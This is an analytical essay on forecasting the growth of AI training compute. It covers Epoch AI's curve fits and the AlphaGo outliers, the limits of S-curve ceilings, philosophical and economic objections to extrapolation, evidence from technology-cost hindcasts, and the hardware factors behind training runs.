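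| Curve | BIC without the two AlphaGo systems | Latest growth per year | BIC with them | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 222 | 5.3× | 239 | 5.3× |
| Kinked | 202 | 4.2× | 201 | 3.3× |
| Discontinuous | 203 | 4.8× | 195 | 4.4× |
| Hyperbolic | 262 | n/a | 276 | n/a |

Epoch AI prefers to leave out the AlphaGo systems and use the kinked curve, which gives growth of 4.2 times a year after 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. It found a break in every bootstrap sample, though the date of the break ranged from October 2016 to August 2019. Including anywhere from the 5 to the 20 largest models, instead of the ten largest, made little difference.

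With the AlphaGo systems included, Epoch AI reports growth of 3.3 times a year, which comes from the kinked curve. But the discontinuous curve scored six points better on the same data and gave 4.4 times a year. So the evidence that growth slowed is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate afterwards. The four estimates from curves with a break range from 3.3 to 4.8 times a year. Over five years, compute would grow more than six times as much at the highest rate as at the lowest.

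Work from outside Epoch AI gives some support for a break in the trend. *Summary of Scaling AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s. The analysis behind it, by Lohn, used a different definition of the frontier and found a BIC advantage of 32 points for a kinked curve. The break therefore appears under a different method, but Lohn used Epoch AI's data, so it may not appear in other data.

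The BIC scores probably overstate the certainty somewhat. The usual formula treats models as independent observations, but several database entries can share one pre-training run, and companies copy each other's plans. Cross-validation shows a much smaller advantage for the kink. Without the AlphaGo systems, adding it reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. A moderate bend barely changes the fit to the existing data, but growth rates of 5.3 and 4.2 times a year give forecasts that differ by a factor of about three after five years.

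The two criteria sometimes conflict. For Google DeepMind's largest models, the discontinuous curve beat the simple exponential by 34 BIC points but did worse in cross-validation, with an average squared error of 1.50 against 1.37. Epoch AI defaulted to the simple curve, which was reasonable for such a small group of models. But cross-validation mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps, because most of the held-out models fall between earlier and later ones that were used in the fit. To test extrapolation, the analyst has to hold out the latest models.

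### The AlphaGo outliers

Two models could shift the result this much because they were so far from the rest. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* describes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and more than ten times larger than any earlier model. Language models reached that scale two years later.

In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, AlphaGo Zero lay near the end of the period, where an unusually high point makes the fitted slope steeper. In a fit that runs from 2015 or 2016 into the 2020s, it lies near the beginning and makes the slope shallower. Sevilla and colleagues saw this second effect when they fitted only record-setting models. Growth after 2015 looked slower than before when they included the two AlphaGo systems, but about as fast when they left them out.

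Epoch AI excludes the systems because most of their training compute went into simulated games. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. According to the Joint Research Centre, this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training the network on the resulting move took about 10^11, or 540 times less. The Joint Research Centre would count the games as training compute because they depended on the state of the model at the time and had little value for training any other. With the games included, AlphaGo Zero's training compute was very large for 2017, but it was fairly ordinary if only the updates to the network count.

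The table behind Epoch AI's current fit lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, at least 150 times below the earlier figures. The size of the reduction suggests that the new figures omit the compute used for self-play. By these figures, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model listed up to its release, and Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute a year earlier. Refitting with both AlphaGo systems at these values would probably give a rate closer to 4.2 than to 3.3.

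### The current rate and the cost of a small error

Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year (90% interval 4 to 6) is for the five largest language models at release since 2020. This doesn't contradict the slowdown to a factor of 4.2 a year, because the fit covers only language models and starts after the break.

Starting in 2020 also leaves out a period when language models were catching up. In the 2024 analysis, the training compute of notable language models had grown by a factor of 9.5 a year since June 2017, because they started far below the largest game-playing and image models and then overtook them. Among the top ten language models, growth slowed around the middle of 2020 to a factor of about 5 a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Extrapolating the earlier rate would have treated a one-off climb as permanent. An even smaller sample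 can be worse. Epoch AI estimated growth by a factor of 10.9 a year from OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, with an interval of 4 to 63.

The small difference between growing 4 and 6 times a year compounds into a large one. The table starts from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3.

| Growth per year | Largest run in mid-2025 | Largest run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
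| 4× | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 5× | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 6× | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |

The largest known run, Grok 4 (July 2025, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP), lies between the paths for growth of 4 and 5 times a year, so it gives little help in choosing between them. By mid-2030 the two paths are almost a factor of ten apart. The faster path reaches 3 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2029, about 17 months before the slower one. Between the ends of the full interval, 4 and 6 times a year, the forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of 58.

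Restarting the projection from Grok 4 would narrow that to about 8, because the uncertain rate would compound for only five years. But the forecast would then depend on an outside estimate of one company's training run. It would also put the largest run at nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, about ten times the largest run that Epoch AI knows of.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

None of the four curves in Epoch AI's comparison levels off, so the comparison could not have detected an approaching ceiling. Adding a curve that levels off would have helped less than one might expect.

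Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the difficulty with the logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve. For training compute C and ceiling L, it obeys

dC/dt = k × C × (1 − C/L).

While C is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and C grows exponentially at rate k. As C approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is

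C = L × x / (1 + x), with x = e^(k(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. The exponential that matches it at early dates is L × x. If f = C/L is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, then f = x / (1 + x), so 1 − f = 1 / (1 + x), and

C = L × x × (1 − f).

The logistic curve therefore equals the matching exponential multiplied by 1 − f, where f is the fraction of the ceiling the logistic curve has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. The next table assumes initial growth of 5 times a year.

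| Fraction of ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Gap in orders of magnitude | Growth per year at that moment | Time left until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.004 | 4.9× | 34 months |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 | 4.3× | 16 months |
| 25% | 25% | 0.12 | 3.3× | 8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 2.2× | 0 |

The times follow from x = f / (1 − f), where f is the fraction of the ceiling reached. Because x grows fivefold each year, it takes ln 9 / ln 5 = 1.37 years, or about 16 months, to rise from 1/9 (10% of the ceiling) to 1 (50%).

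A 10% gap is undetectable when compute estimates are uncertain by a factor of two and frontier models typically lie a factor of five above or below their trend line. Even an analyst who knew the true exponential exactly would need more than 900 frontier models from that stage for a shortfall of this size (0.05 orders of magnitude) to reach two standard errors, and only a handful are released each year.

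Suppose the ceiling on a single training run were 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 would have been at 10% of it in July 2025, and a fit to data through that month would have looked about the same as if there were no ceiling. By late November 2026, the largest run would have reached half the ceiling, and growth would have slowed from 5 times a year to 2.2 times a year. But the largest run would still have been only a factor of two below the exponential, and outside estimates of a single model's compute are often off by more than that.

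If the process is logistic, three exact values determine the curve, so noise-free data would be enough to recover the ceiling. But Sandberg and colleagues construct S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling and only then start to slow. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would not distinguish them. An industry that grows freely until it runs out of some resource would behave more like these curves than like a logistic one. If an analyst fits a logistic curve anyway, its ceiling comes from the assumed shape, and the apparent precision is spurious.

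S-curves fitted too early tend to misplace both the turning point and the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as cases came in. Until the real turning point arrived, the fits placed it close to the current date, and the predicted final number of cases swung widely. They also cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a similar result with synthetic data. When the observations stop around the middle of a logistic curve, the range of plausible ceilings is extremely wide.

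A forecaster who fits an S-curve to early data and concludes that growth has peaked therefore has no better evidence than one who fits an exponential and finds no peak. This objection applies to Ge and colleagues' S-curve for AI capabilities as much as to any exponential for training compute.

### What a good fit establishes

R², the fraction of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for, is a poor measure of how far to trust a trend, though people often cite it to defend an extrapolation. One reason is that it depends on the length of the period. Sevilla and colleagues got an R² of 0.70 for all models from 2010 to 2022, but only 0.33 for 2016 to 2022, although the doubling time was only slightly longer, at 6.7 months instead of 5.6. At the same growth rate, compute grows by more orders of magnitude over a longer period, so the scatter around the line is smaller relative to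 the total growth.

For the period its data cover, a fit can establish the average growth rate and the typical error, and it can rule out some curve shapes. Epoch AI's comparison is strong evidence that the compute of frontier models did not accelerate steadily between 2010 and 2024, since the hyperbolic curve scored 37 to 39 BIC points worse than a straight line. It is also good evidence that growth slowed around 2018. But the data equally support any two curves that nearly coincide up to the last point, even if they are far apart five years later. A forecaster who prefers the straight line needs some other reason, such as a record of similar trends that continued or knowledge of what drives this trend.

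Sevilla and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the training compute of 26 models from 1952 to 2011 and found a doubling time of 19.6 months. The fit has an R² of 0.83, higher than any of their fits to all models together in later periods. Extending the trend by ten years would have given growth by a factor of about 70. At the rate they found for 2010 to 2022, compute grows by a factor of nearly three million in ten years.

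## Whether a trend needs a known cause before it is trusted

A forecaster who relied on the trend fitted to models from 1952 to 2011 could not have seen from the data that training compute was about to grow much faster. Someone who understood why it had grown so slowly might have noticed when that reason no longer applied. This is the intuitive case for requiring a known cause, and philosophy, economics and forecasting research each supply a further argument. These arguments are weaker than they first seem, and in a large set of tests, forecasters who ignored causes altogether did fairly well.

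### Goodman's riddle

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue". An object is grue if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the two statements disagree about every emerald first examined after that date.

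The same trick works on any trend. "The largest training run grows by a factor of 5 a year" and "the largest training run grows by a factor of 5 a year until the end of 2027, then stays the same size" both fit every model released so far. Even exact figures from every developer would not resolve the riddle. The S-shaped curves of Sandberg and colleagues, which are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, are a less contrived example.

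Goodman argued that the second statement can't be dismissed just because it mentions a date and the first doesn't, since which one needs a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". The choice of chart scale matters in a similar way. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steepening curve on an ordinary one, so extending a straight line gives different forecasts on different charts.

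A known mechanism can give a forecaster a reason to prefer one continuation of a trend, but that reason also rests on past experience. If growth came from spare chip-making capacity, for example, the forecaster can expect it to slow when the capacity runs out. This assumes that new factories will go on taking years to build and that companies will go on wanting chips, and a follower of Goodman could suppose that either will hold only until a certain date. The riddle shows that choosing a continuation always requires an assumption beyond the data, but that assumption need not be a mechanism. Goodman himself favoured terms that people had often used in past predictions, which suggests a practical test of how well people did when they extended similar trends.

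### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas attacked the way economists used statistical models to advise on policy. The classic example is the Phillips curve. In data from earlier decades, years with higher inflation tended to have lower unemployment, and many economists inferred that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But the relation depended on what firms and workers expected. Once a government lets inflation rise permanently, people come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The curve had been fitted to people's behaviour under the old policy, and the new policy changed that behaviour.

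Training compute looks vulnerable to the same failure, because it grows only when a few companies decide to do larger training runs. A legal threshold at 10^26 FLOP gives a developer a reason to stop just short of it. An agreement between developers to limit their own progress, like the one OpenAI proposed in late 2026, could also change what they build. A trend fitted to data from before such a change can't show how companies would respond to it.

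Lucas, however, objected only to using a past regularity to predict the effects of a new policy. His objection doesn't apply to a compute forecast that assumes laws and incentives will stay roughly as they are, although such a forecast is only as good as that assumption. It does apply to using the fitted line to predict the effects of a cap on training runs. Under a cap, companies might train several smaller models or spend more on experiments, and their behaviour without a cap gives little indication of which they would do.

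People's awareness of a trend can also help to sustain it. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, began as a description. Sarma and colleagues write that the American semiconductor industry later used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and that firms invested to avoid falling behind it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If AI developers expect their rivals to train models five times larger next year and buy chips accordingly, that expectation helps to keep the trend going. It would be a kind of cause, but the trend could rely on it only as long as developers kept expecting the growth to continue.

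### Causal forces

Forecasting researchers have tested more directly whether knowing about causes improves an extrapolation. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) classifies the influences on a series by the direction in which they push it. Growth forces, such as a company's sales efforts, push the series up whatever its recent trend, and decay forces push it down. Supporting forces reinforce the series' current direction, opposing forces push against it, and regressing forces pull the series towards a normal value.

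Their rule was not to extrapolate a trend that runs against the forces acting on it. One of their examples is inventories in France. Large stocks are expensive to hold and small ones leave customers unserved, so firms tend to reverse movements in either direction. Extending a recent rise gave a forecast error 1.7 times that of assuming no change.

They tested the idea on 126 annual economic and demographic series. For each one, they compared a forecast of no change with a standard method that extends the recent trend. The table shows the trend method's error divided by the no-change error, so values below 1 mean the trend method was more accurate.

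| Forces and recent trend | Number of series | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 84 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Direction of forces unknown | 22 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Conflict | 20 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

Where the forces agreed with the trend, extrapolating cut the six-year error by more than half. Where they conflicted, extrapolating did slightly better at six years by the measure in the table, but its median percentage error was 19.9%, compared with 11.9% for the no-change forecast.

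Armstrong and Collopy then looked at conflicting trends in four other data sets, where the no-change forecast reduced long-range errors by about 43%. But three-quarters of those forecasts concerned the number of US Navy personnel in each pay grade, and the researchers classed all of these as conflicts because they lacked better information. The rule is plausible and the evidence favours it, but the evidence is less varied than the number of forecasts suggests.

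The middle row of the table is the most relevant to AI compute. For 22 series, Armstrong and Collopy could not tell which way the forces pushed, and extrapolating still reduced the six-year error by 36%. Not knowing the cause made the trend less useful, but it still improved the forecasts. In such cases, their full forecasting procedure keeps the trend but gives some weight to the no-change forecast and shrinks the trend as the horizon lengthens.

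They also asked for only crude knowledge. An analyst can label a product's sales "growth" without knowing whether lower prices, advertising or wider distribution is responsible. Someone who knows only that rival companies want bigger models has identified a causal force in this sense, but still does not know when the growth will end.

Better knowledge of a subject seems to improve forecasts under the right conditions. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy reviewed a method that weights several extrapolations according to what the analyst knows about the subject. When that knowledge was good and relevant, the series was well behaved, the trend was strong and the horizon was long, the method's errors were a third smaller than those of a simple average. Without those conditions, the extra knowledge neither helped nor harmed. Training compute has a strong trend, and the forecasts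 people care about have long horizons, so knowledge of the subject should help to forecast it.

Knowing what drives a series also helps when different forces act on different parts of it. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split series into parts and forecast each separately. This more than halved the error for nine series that wholly or partly met their conditions, and made little difference for three that did not.

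An accounting breakdown of training compute can become useful in the same way once the forecaster projects its factors differently. For example, the forecaster might hold training runs at nine months while the number of chips keeps growing.

### Trend forecasts for 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested cost forecasts that took no account of causes. They collected yearly cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They applied the same forecasting rule to each technology at every possible past date, using only the previous six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead. These hindcasts produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

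The rule treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is the shock in year t. To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst takes the latest value and adds τ times the average yearly change in the past data. That average depends only on the first and last observations, because the values in between cancel out.

Unlike a fitted line extended forward, this forecast starts from the latest observation, even if that lies well off the line. It also assumes that shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes a technology 20% more expensive than the trend implied, the forecaster expects it to improve at the old rate from the new level, not to return to the old path.

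The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicts, after an adjustment for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, although few series are long enough to test this. The errors include the effect of sharp changes of trend in some of the records. Farmer and Lafond concluded that a forecaster can capture long-term trends "with no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories".

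The hindcasts confirmed that the model predicts the size of its own errors. Those errors can be very large, so this result does not show that the forecasts were accurate.

### How the error grows with distance

If the forecaster estimates the average from m past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's basic formula for the error τ years ahead is

mean squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

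K is the yearly volatility, or the typical size of a shock. Inside the last bracket, the τ term accounts for the shocks that will accumulate before the target date, and the τ²/m term accounts for the error in the estimated average, which the forecast repeats every year. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) adjusts for having to estimate K from the same few observations, and it requires m to be greater than 3.

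Suppose the yearly growth of the largest training run has a volatility of K = 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 2. A forecaster with m = 6 past changes who looks τ = 4 years ahead gets

0.3² × 5/3 × (4 + 16/6) = 0.09 × 1.67 × 6.67 = 1.0.

The square root is also 1.0, so the typical error is one order of magnitude. A trend of 5 times a year predicts that compute will grow 625-fold in four years. With an error of that size, the actual growth would be about 60-fold or about 6,000-fold. The next table gives the typical error for other horizons and for a longer record, still with K = 0.3.

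| Years ahead | Error with 6 past changes | Error with 15 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 (factor of 2.6) | 0.33 (factor of 2.2) |
| 2 | 0.63 (factor of 4.3) | 0.49 (factor of 3.1) |
| 4 | 1.00 (factor of 10) | 0.73 (factor of 5.4) |
| 10 | 2.00 (factor of 100) | 1.32 (factor of 21) |

Even with unlimited past data, the typical forecast error after four years would be 0.6 orders of magnitude, because learning more about past shocks does not make future ones smaller.

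In the technology data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, but the formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. This positive autocorrelation makes forecasts worse because successive shocks reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling. Farmer and Lafond modelled it by letting a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the following year. Their model matched the observed errors well with θ = 0.63, but understated the squared errors by about a factor of two when autocorrelation was left out.

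In the worked example, θ = 0.63 raises the typical error from 1.0 order of magnitude (a factor of 10) to about 1.3 (a factor of nearly 20). The higher figure is approximate because the extended formula is less accurate with so few observations. The right value of θ is also uncertain, since direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25.

The illustrative value K = 0.3 is plausible. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and they fitted two curves to this relation. At growth of 5 times a year, one curve gives K = 0.31 orders of magnitude and the other gives 0.54, which would raise the four-year error to 1.8 even without autocorrelation. Both values are extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only a factor of 2.3 a year.

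### Wright's law and the plain time trend

Another way to test the value of a mechanism is to give forecasters one and see how much their forecasts improve. The best-known candidate is Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It states that the cost per unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, presumably because manufacturers learn from experience. For solar panels, the cost falls by about 23% per doubling.

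Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Wright's law with a plain time trend on 51 products and technologies, nearly the same set as before. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew how much of each product the world would make, but it still did only slightly better than the time trend. When one method was too optimistic about a technology, the other usually was too, by a similar amount.

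One could conclude that knowing the mechanism adds almost nothing. But the arithmetic of the two rules offers another explanation. Wright's law states that

yearly change in log cost = ω × yearly change in log cumulative production,

where ω is a negative number specific to the technology. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, the right-hand side is the constant ω × r, and Wright's law turns into a time trend. For solar panels, ω is −0.38 and r is 0.318 in natural logarithms, which gives a change of −0.121 a year. The time trend fitted directly to prices also gives −0.121.

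Cumulative production nearly always grows steadily, even when yearly production doesn't, because one good or bad year barely changes a large running total. If yearly production grows by about 10% a year with random ups and downs, the growth rate of the cumulative total has only about 5% as much variance as the growth rate of yearly production, by Lafond and colleagues' approximation. Because growth in the supposed cause, cumulative production, varies so little, the data can't be used to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

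So the near-tie is weak evidence that mechanisms add little. It comes from periods when the proposed cause was itself growing exponentially, and in such periods a correct mechanism and a plain trend should give the same forecast. The forecasts would differ if production slowed. For example, if the cumulative output of solar panels grew by 5% a year over the next decade instead of the 37% a year it averaged in the data, the time trend would still predict a 70% fall in prices, whereas Wright's law would predict a 17% fall.

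Which forecast is right depends on whether experience causes the savings, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Lower prices also increase sales, so falling costs may partly cause the growth in experience. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and colleagues, who found costs still falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially, which favours the time trend.

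The comparison still suggests that understanding the drivers of training compute helps forecasters when one of those drivers is about to slow. While the drivers grow steadily, a forecaster who understands them will do about as well as one who only extends the trend line. Hindcasts over steady periods include few slowdowns, so they rarely show the benefit of understanding the drivers. Even when a slowdown is coming, understanding a driver helps only if it is easier to predict than the trend itself. For example, knowing that chip supply determines training compute is of little use to someone who can't forecast chip supply.

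### Official forecasts of solar power

Solar power is a standard example of growth that experts wrongly expected to slow. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, which implied growth of about 12% a year. The world passed that level in 2016. If capacity had grown at 37% a year, the rate Lafond and colleagues found for cumulative production, it would have reached 244 gigawatts in mid-2017. The 37% rate comes partly from data after 2009, so this isn't a clean test of extrapolation, but the resulting date is off by only about a year, compared with 14 years for the agency's projection.

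The trend was less accurate over a longer period. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy use had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, while total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar's share of the world's energy would rise from 0.22% to 20% by 2027. For comparison, they cited the agency's "high renewable" scenario, in which solar panels supply 16% of the world's *electricity* in 2050, a figure the agency had recently raised from 11%.

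By 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity. Its share needs to slightly more than double by 2050 to reach 16%, so the agency's scenario looks much too low. But Farmer and Lafond's trend put solar at about 7% of *all* energy by 2024. Since electricity generation accounts for about 40% of the world's energy use, the trend was too high by a factor of roughly 2.5. Growth had slowed, though far less than the agency assumed.

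The case is good evidence against forecasting a slowdown merely because growth can't last forever, but weaker evidence for extending an exponential over several orders of magnitude. Knowledge of the industry did not reliably prevent errors either. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond.

### Whether the record carries over to training compute

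The hindcasts tested forecasts of unit production costs, while training compute is a total that someone has to pay for. Once engineers have found a cheaper way to make a transistor, the method is rarely lost, so costs can stay low even without further investment. But a company that trained a huge model last year has to decide again whether to pay for a larger one.

Only part of the growth in compute resembles the series that Farmer and Lafond studied. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about a quarter of the growth in a trend where compute increases fivefold each year. Most of the rest depends on companies' willingness to spend more.

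Farmer and Lafond's brief exploratory work on production suggested that it is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential. They point out that the growth of wind power changed abruptly around 1988, and that someone who extended the trend in nuclear power in 1980 would have been far too optimistic. In Lafond and colleagues' data, a typical yearly shock for wind turbines changed the cost by about 5% and production by more than 70%. For solar panels the two were much closer, at about 17% and 22%.

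Most of Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts also tested whether a trend would hold over a modest change in scale, not a thousandfold one. The median technology in their data became about 7% cheaper each year, which cuts its cost by a factor of about 4 over 20 years, the longest horizon they tested. Training compute growing 5 times a year increases by that factor in ten months.

Two exceptions are transistors, whose cost fell by about eight orders of magnitude over 38 years of data, and DRAM memory chips, whose cost fell by about seven. They show that an exponential can last over such a range, but both come from one industry, which used Moore's law as a plan for much of that time. The data set does not include processor clock speed, which stopped rising exponentially in the mid-2000s.

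Successful technologies are also more likely to have long records. Lafond and colleagues drew most of their data from published studies of experience curves and warn that the sample is probably strongly biased. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making plastics.

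The selection of the 53 technologies also used hindsight. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 others because their complete records showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive over the period. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but that test can't correct for the exclusion of the 13 that didn't improve.

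The arithmetic of errors carries over best. Shocks to training compute are probably persistent, since a cluster that opens a year late delays the models that depend on it. If they are persistent, errors should build up roughly as the formula describes. There is much less reason to assume that the average growth rate will hold over several more orders of magnitude. The formula assumes that it will, so, like a fitted line, it can't predict a ceiling.

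### The two sides on AI compute

Critics of extrapolating AI compute can point to OpenAI's 2018 trend line, which fitted the data well but was badly wrong within three years.

Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Until about 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. If that is right, someone who had asked in 2017 how much spare hardware was left might have expected the slowdown, which could not be predicted from the fitted line alone.

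Defenders can reply that this is easier to see in hindsight. Epoch AI isn't confident in the explanation even now, and an analyst in 2017 could have named several possible bottlenecks without knowing which would matter or when. The solar forecasts suggest that a general expectation that growth must slow can lead people to underestimate it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, made his objection about a trend in AI capabilities that he said nobody could explain. The objection applies less well to compute, because analysts can count the chips and dollars behind a training run but not the sources of a model's ability. Sarma and colleagues reflect this difference when they rate compute trends among the most robust signals available to forecasters of advanced AI, though they are cautious about extrapolation. Their rating concerns how consistent and independent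 the signal is, not how accurately it predicts any particular year.

By contrast, in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán defend growth of 4 to 5 times a year as a starting point, to be adjusted for any specific bottleneck. They argue that extrapolating from GPT-3 at this rate comes close to the estimated compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. That check is weaker than it looks because both models were in the data used to estimate the rate. Data from before GPT-3's release give growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Extrapolated from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra's release three and a half years later, those two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 15.

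Their position is still hard to dismiss, because a critic who rejects the baseline needs another one. Over the whole period since 2010, assuming no growth would have been much less accurate than extrapolating the trend, although it would have been more accurate between 2018 and 2021, when the largest training run less than doubled. Armstrong and Collopy's results also favour a weakened trend over no trend when the causes are unknown. The critics' best answer is that people start to treat a baseline as the forecast. Readers remember "4 to 5 times a year" and forget that it was meant as a starting point, before any bottlenecks were considered.

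Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends a bolder default for people who don't understand the process behind a trend: expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the trend in training compute began in 2010, this rule gives it another 16 years, and growth of 5 times a year would multiply compute by about 150 billion. If we count only from the slowdown in 2018, growth of 4.2 times a year would still multiply it by nearly 100,000. Both figures are well above the roughly 10,000-fold growth that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated was possible before power and other constraints set in. Alexander recommends the rule only when people have no better information, and even a rough estimate of the available electricity is better.

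## The physical drivers: chips, clusters, power and training time

A training run needs chips, a building to house them, electricity and time. Analysts can estimate how fast each is growing and what limits it. The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, utilisation and training time, so using twice as many chips for one and a half times as long triples the compute if the other factors stay the same. Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way.

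### How much each factor contributed

Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential to each factor for models that were among the ten largest at release, starting in 2018.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Product of the three, for models with all three | 4.27× | 3.58 to 4.93 |
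| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74 to 4.62 |

Multiplying the first three rates gives 3.6, which is less than the measured 4.2. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of two. The two figures differ because Epoch AI often knows one factor for a model but not the others, so each of the three lines is fitted to a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI fitted a line to the product of the three factors, using only models for which it knew all three, it got 4.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from the measured rate.

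The gap can be explained without rising utilisation. Utilisation grew by about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would raise the 3.6 figure to 4.0, but a trend that small in so few models may not be real.

### Speed per chip and utilisation

A chip's peak speed rises when engineers fit more transistors onto it or when developers switch to shorter number formats. Switching an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles its peak speed, which equals two years of progress at a growth rate of 1.41 times a year. Developers can't repeat this many times, because two halvings take them from 16 bits to 4, which leaves little to cut.

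Utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Starting from 40%, a typical assumption, growth of 1.1 times a year would reach that ceiling in under ten years, and the practical limit is lower. In larger runs, chips spend more time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that this starts to limit language model training at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If the largest run grows 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would reach that size in late 2027. Processing more text in parallel could raise the limit.

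### The longest useful training run

Training for longer is a simple way to get more compute out of a cluster, but it means committing early to chips and methods that keep getting better. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date. A run of T years must start T years before that date, with the technology available then. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the starting technology is worse by a factor of e^(−gT) than what the developer could have had at the deadline. The value of the run is therefore proportional to

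V = T × e^(−gT).

The slope of V is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT), which is positive for short runs and reaches zero at T = 1/g. Any run longer than 1/g would have done better by starting later.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula by multiplying the price-performance of hardware at the start date by the time remaining. With hardware improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, the longest useful run is 3.6 years. Including better algorithms, at 0.541 a year, shortens it to 1.2 years. Including budget growth as well shortens it to 6.5 months, because a developer who waits can also afford more chips. Budget growth matters less if developers can add new chips during a run, and a May 2026 update gives 10.2 months for that case.

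Epoch AI later revised the inputs and left budgets out. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance by 1.35 times, so

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40,

and 1/g is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. On the trend fitted to 38 large language models, training times growing 1.4 times a year reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

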